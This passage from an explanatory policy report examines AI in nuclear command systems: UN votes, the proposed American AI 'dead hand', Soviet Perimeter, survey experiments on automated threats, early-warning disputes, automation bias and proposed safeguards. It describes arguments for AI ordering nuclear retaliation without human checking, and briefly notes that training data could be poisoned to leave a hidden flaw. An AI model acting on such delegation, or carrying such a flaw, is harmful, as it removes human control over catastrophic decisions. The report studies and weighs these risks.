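The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarizes the reasons some of the nuclear-armed states gave.

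| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI–nuclear risks beyond NC3, and differences in how states run NC3 and what they disclose |
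| India | Abstained | None reported |

None of the reported reasons for the six votes against implies support for letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Three of the six had already promised human control of every critical action. They objected that the Assembly had listed the dangers of AI in NC3 and left out the benefits. The only benefits the Assembly mentioned were for disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up their weapons.

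Britain, France and the United States may also have disliked the scope of the demand, although Mennesson and Harjani do not report this as a reason. The three governments' own policies cover actions critical to a nuclear decision, but the Assembly asked for control and oversight of the systems as a whole, which could include routine programs that reroute messages or schedule repairs. The three voted against a text that allowed AI in NC3, saying it was too negative about the technology, so they are very unlikely to accept a complete ban.

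The American vote has caused some confusion because the Assembly adopted a second resolution, on military AI in general, the same day. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American warning about a "global governance regime" for AI, but the US delegation was explaining its vote on the general resolution. Britain, France and China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it, so their reservations were about the nuclear one. Klare also describes the nuclear resolution as a call for humans to keep "ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons", but the Assembly asked more broadly for human control of the whole command system.

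Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution matters mainly because it gives states a place to keep talking. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session, and states have yet to work out what counts as control or oversight, or how anyone could hold a government accountable for systems it keeps secret. Other forums have done less. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brings most of the nuclear powers together with states that have renounced the weapons, failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

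The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, discussed AI at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, reports that the 75 parties warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control but did not demand that AI be removed from NC3, even though they have no nuclear forces of their own that removal would affect.

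## Which uses of AI in nuclear systems do experts disagree about?

Very few experts dispute the narrow version of the consensus, that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, is the best-known challenge to it. It suggested that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose a response and order it. Most other disputes are about uses that leave the launch order to a person, such as software that assesses whether a warning is real.

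### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin began their argument with shrinking warning times. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They expected new Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it further, and quoted a RAND Corporation engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Radar might detect a stealthy cruise missile too late to give even six minutes of warning.

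The command system is a likely target. If incoming weapons arrive before the president can send an order, they could kill the country's leaders or cut their links to the forces. Lowther and McGiffin argued that deterrence depends on an adversary believing retaliation is certain, so one that thought it could prevent the order might be tempted to strike first.

They proposed that the president decide before any attack, instead of after a warning as now, which response suited which kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces. A president would have made a decision of sorts, perhaps years earlier, but no person would check that the attack was real. That violates the narrow version on any ordinary reading.

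This was only one of four options in the article. The others were to build forces that could absorb a first strike, to attack first on intelligence that an enemy was about to strike, and to put adversaries under the same time pressure by placing American weapons close to them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He was right that many of them ignored the other three options, but the Bulletin described the AI option accurately.

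Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed nearly every step of this argument. In *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), he pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route, so it gives leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. He added that Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens coastal cities but could not reach inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. He conceded that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but noted that they have been one for decades.

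O'Brien also doubted that the system would have accurate information about what was happening. An adversary has strong reasons to feed false data to American sensors before a war and to destroy those sensors once it starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, and O'Brien replied that Go players can always see where the pieces are.

His most practical objection was that the United States can assure retaliation more cheaply. Some of its missile submarines are always at sea, where a first strike is unlikely to hit them. They could carry a letter of last resort, in which a leader tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. As with the dead hand, the leader decides in advance, but an officer still judges whether the country has really been attacked.

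Lowther answered that people expect perfection from AI but not from humans, who make mistakes under stress and give in to groupthink. He wrote that the United States has avoided nuclear accidents by layering its safeguards, and that any AI would need the same. This argument is fair for AI in general but weaker for the dead hand, which is meant to save time, because each layer of checking takes time.

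### How the Soviet system worked

"Dead hand" is the Western nickname for Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in case an American strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe how it worked in *Delegating Destruction*. Once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

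Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to a human. It arguably satisfies the narrow version, although an officer alone in a bunker might have had little information beyond the sensor data. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that their system would go further, since it would choose the response itself. They cited a former commander of Russia's missile forces who said that Perimeter was still working and had been improved. Some media reports claim that it now uses AI, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website.

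### Would an automated threat work?

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied a more aggressive reason to automate, which is to make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make the threat more believable, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching. A driver in a game of chicken can win in a similar way, by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

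To test this, they gave British respondents a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether they would support British strikes despite it.

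| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up by about 12 percentage points | Lower; 20% were strongly opposed to defying it, against 11% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up | No significant change |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | None; about 39% in both versions | Down by about 9 percentage points |

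Each member of the public read one version, while the members of parliament read both in random order. Respondents to the first survey read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that line from the two later surveys because it might have exaggerated the effect.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) found that automation made the threat more believable to the public and made the politicians more willing to back down. It calls these effects "meaningful but modest", and only the first survey found both clearly. Oddly, the politicians backed down more often without thinking nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

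Survey respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving that its system was on, because it would not share the code and could gain from bluffing.

Schwartz and Horowitz urge NATO countries to avoid automated launch and propose a treaty against it, though they admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. Their results show why a government might still be tempted. It might fear losing its leaders, or it might want to frighten an opponent into retreat, which could appeal even to a state whose leaders are safe. Russia, the country in the scenario, has made no public commitment to human control.

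### How much AI is already in use

Pentagon officials talk much less about automated nuclear retaliation than about ordinary software. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" as the department adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as one area where integration has continued. Three months earlier, the head of US Strategic Command had described AI as integral to the command's mission. Both accounts can be true, since the command does a great deal of planning and analysis that does not involve launch orders.

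The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, discussed its emerging findings on AI in NC3 with military practitioners at Strategic Command's symposium in the summer of 2026 (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

A notice from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gives a better idea of what the military wants. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), DIU asks companies for software that combines radar, satellite images, video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. The software must show its reasoning, attach a confidence score to each result and send results straight to other machines. Its alerts should support work with a human in the loop, a human on the loop or full automation.

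*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats the Pentagon's AI project as missile defence, while Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear early warning. The project notice does not mention nuclear command. But information about incoming missiles is useful for both purposes, so a tool the military buys to shoot missiles down could later inform a decision about retaliation, even if no one had formally decided to put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

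### Where the experts part

In January 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI for nuclear decision-making (*PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Sarah Mineiro, a defence consultant, argued that AI suits almost all of nuclear command, control and communications, except automated release of nuclear weapons with no human on the loop, and that missile warning already depends on it. Taken literally, her position would allow a system that fires unless someone stops it, but she had warned the audience that she was exaggerating a little for the debate. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, called AI "completely unreliable" for such a mission. But he thought using AI to design computer chips was sensible, and he distinguished the systems that shape decisions from the rest of the nuclear enterprise.

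Experts disagree least about routine uses. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees room for AI in planning and in predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part will fail. Network defence is also fairly uncontroversial, because software can search a country's own command system for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. Scharre warned, however, that an adversary could poison the data used to train an AI system, leaving a flaw that stays hidden until the adversary exploits it.

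Experts disagree more about early warning. Agahi describes how software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and militaries have recorded many launches that could be used to train it. But nobody has data from a nuclear war, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a system trained on other crises could misread the signals in a nuclear one. A program that identifies missiles well may therefore still be bad at judging whether a nuclear attack has begun. Scharre argued more generally that AI fails in unfamiliar situations. That claim has become weaker as models have improved since the debate, but there is still no data from a nuclear war to train them on.

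Critics sometimes understate the case for using AI to combine intelligence. O'Brien, who rejected the dead hand, cited the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk*. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of it loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Before then, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba, where nuclear warheads had probably arrived. Software that matched the photographs in time could have given them a strong reason not to attack.

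But Shanahan warned, the Arms Control Association notes, that combining data into a single coherent picture may give leaders false confidence in the information behind it. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, to show the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Bad intelligence can cause such a disaster without any AI, so the strike is better evidence for checking sources than for keeping AI out of nuclear systems.

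Experts even disagree about whether AI gives leaders more time or less. Mineiro reasoned that a missile's flight time is fixed, so every minute software saves on analysis gives the president another minute to think. But that extra time is lost if both sides speed up their forces, or if advisers treat a faster assessment as a reason to respond faster.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that AI might also create a danger unrelated to how warnings are handled, by helping a country track its rivals' nuclear forces. If the rivals came to doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike, they might build more, and keeping a human in the loop would not prevent that.

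### Why a person who trusts the alarm has little control

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 period in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. Over a million periods, it would catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms (99 of roughly 1,099) would be real.

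Attacks are surely rarer than 1 in 10,000 periods. If each period lasted an hour, that rate would mean an attack about every fourteen months. With the same detector and a more realistic rate of attack, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real.

Changing one assumption at a time alters the result a great deal.

| Invented case | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|
| The original detector sounds | 9% |
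| A detector with a tenth as many false alarms sounds | 50% |
| Two independent detectors, each like the original, both sound | 99% |
| The original detector sounds in a crisis, when 1 period in 100 contains an attack | 91% |

Developers of AI for missile warning hope to cut false alarms, and the gain would be large. Adding a second detector helps even more, which is why the United States requires two kinds of sensor to agree. But the 99% figure depends on the two detectors being independent. If one AI program interprets both streams of data, a single flaw could set off both alarms, and their agreement would be only weak evidence of an attack.

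An officer who passes on every alarm because the detector is "99% accurate" is in the loop and has formal control, since no warning goes forward without approval. But the same warnings go forward as would without the officer, including the 1,000 false ones. To change the outcome, the officer needs some knowledge that the detector lacks, such as whether a war was likely that day, and enough time to use it. Stanislav Petrov had such knowledge in 1983, when he doubted that an American attack would involve only five missiles.

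Researchers call this habit of trusting the machine "automation bias". Scharre gave a military example from 2003, when the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Human operators were nominally in control, he said, but they did not understand what the system was doing. He also described drivers who come to trust a self-driving car because it handles most roads well, until it hits a parked fire truck. Some people make the opposite mistake and distrust AI advice too quickly. For example, an officer who had seen hundreds of false alarms might dismiss a real one. Direct evidence about how soldiers treat advice from AI is still limited.

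### Rules for each function

This is why some experts now regard human control as too weak a test. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that it is unclear what meaningful control would mean if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they can't keep up without it. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

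Williams, like the security networks, recommends fail-safe reviews, and she wants them to be regular and independent. Earlier reviews could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. Williams thinks AI may make both assumptions false, so reviewers would have to find out where AI is in use and what depends on it. A state can conduct such a review without trusting a rival or letting in inspectors, but its rivals learn little about whether the review was any good.

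Other proposals would set different rules for different functions, much as Sun Chenghao wants the United States and China to do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises states to avoid automated retaliation altogether and to add fail-safe protocols to other uses where an error could be catastrophic. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for operational safeguards to put the broad principle of human launch authority into practice.

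Another article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, so that regulators would judge a system by its performance. This would be a stricter test than asking whether a human is present, and it would apply equally to old and new software. Calculating that probability would be very hard, though. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis, and he thinks wargames and exercises are necessary but insufficient. He favours the precautionary principle, under which the burden of proof falls on those who want to add AI.

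The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that military officials be required to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check them. It also recommends that nuclear-armed states give up plans for prompt retaliation. A president who did not have to respond before the missiles landed could wait to see whether an alarm was real, and would have much less need for AI that saves a few minutes.
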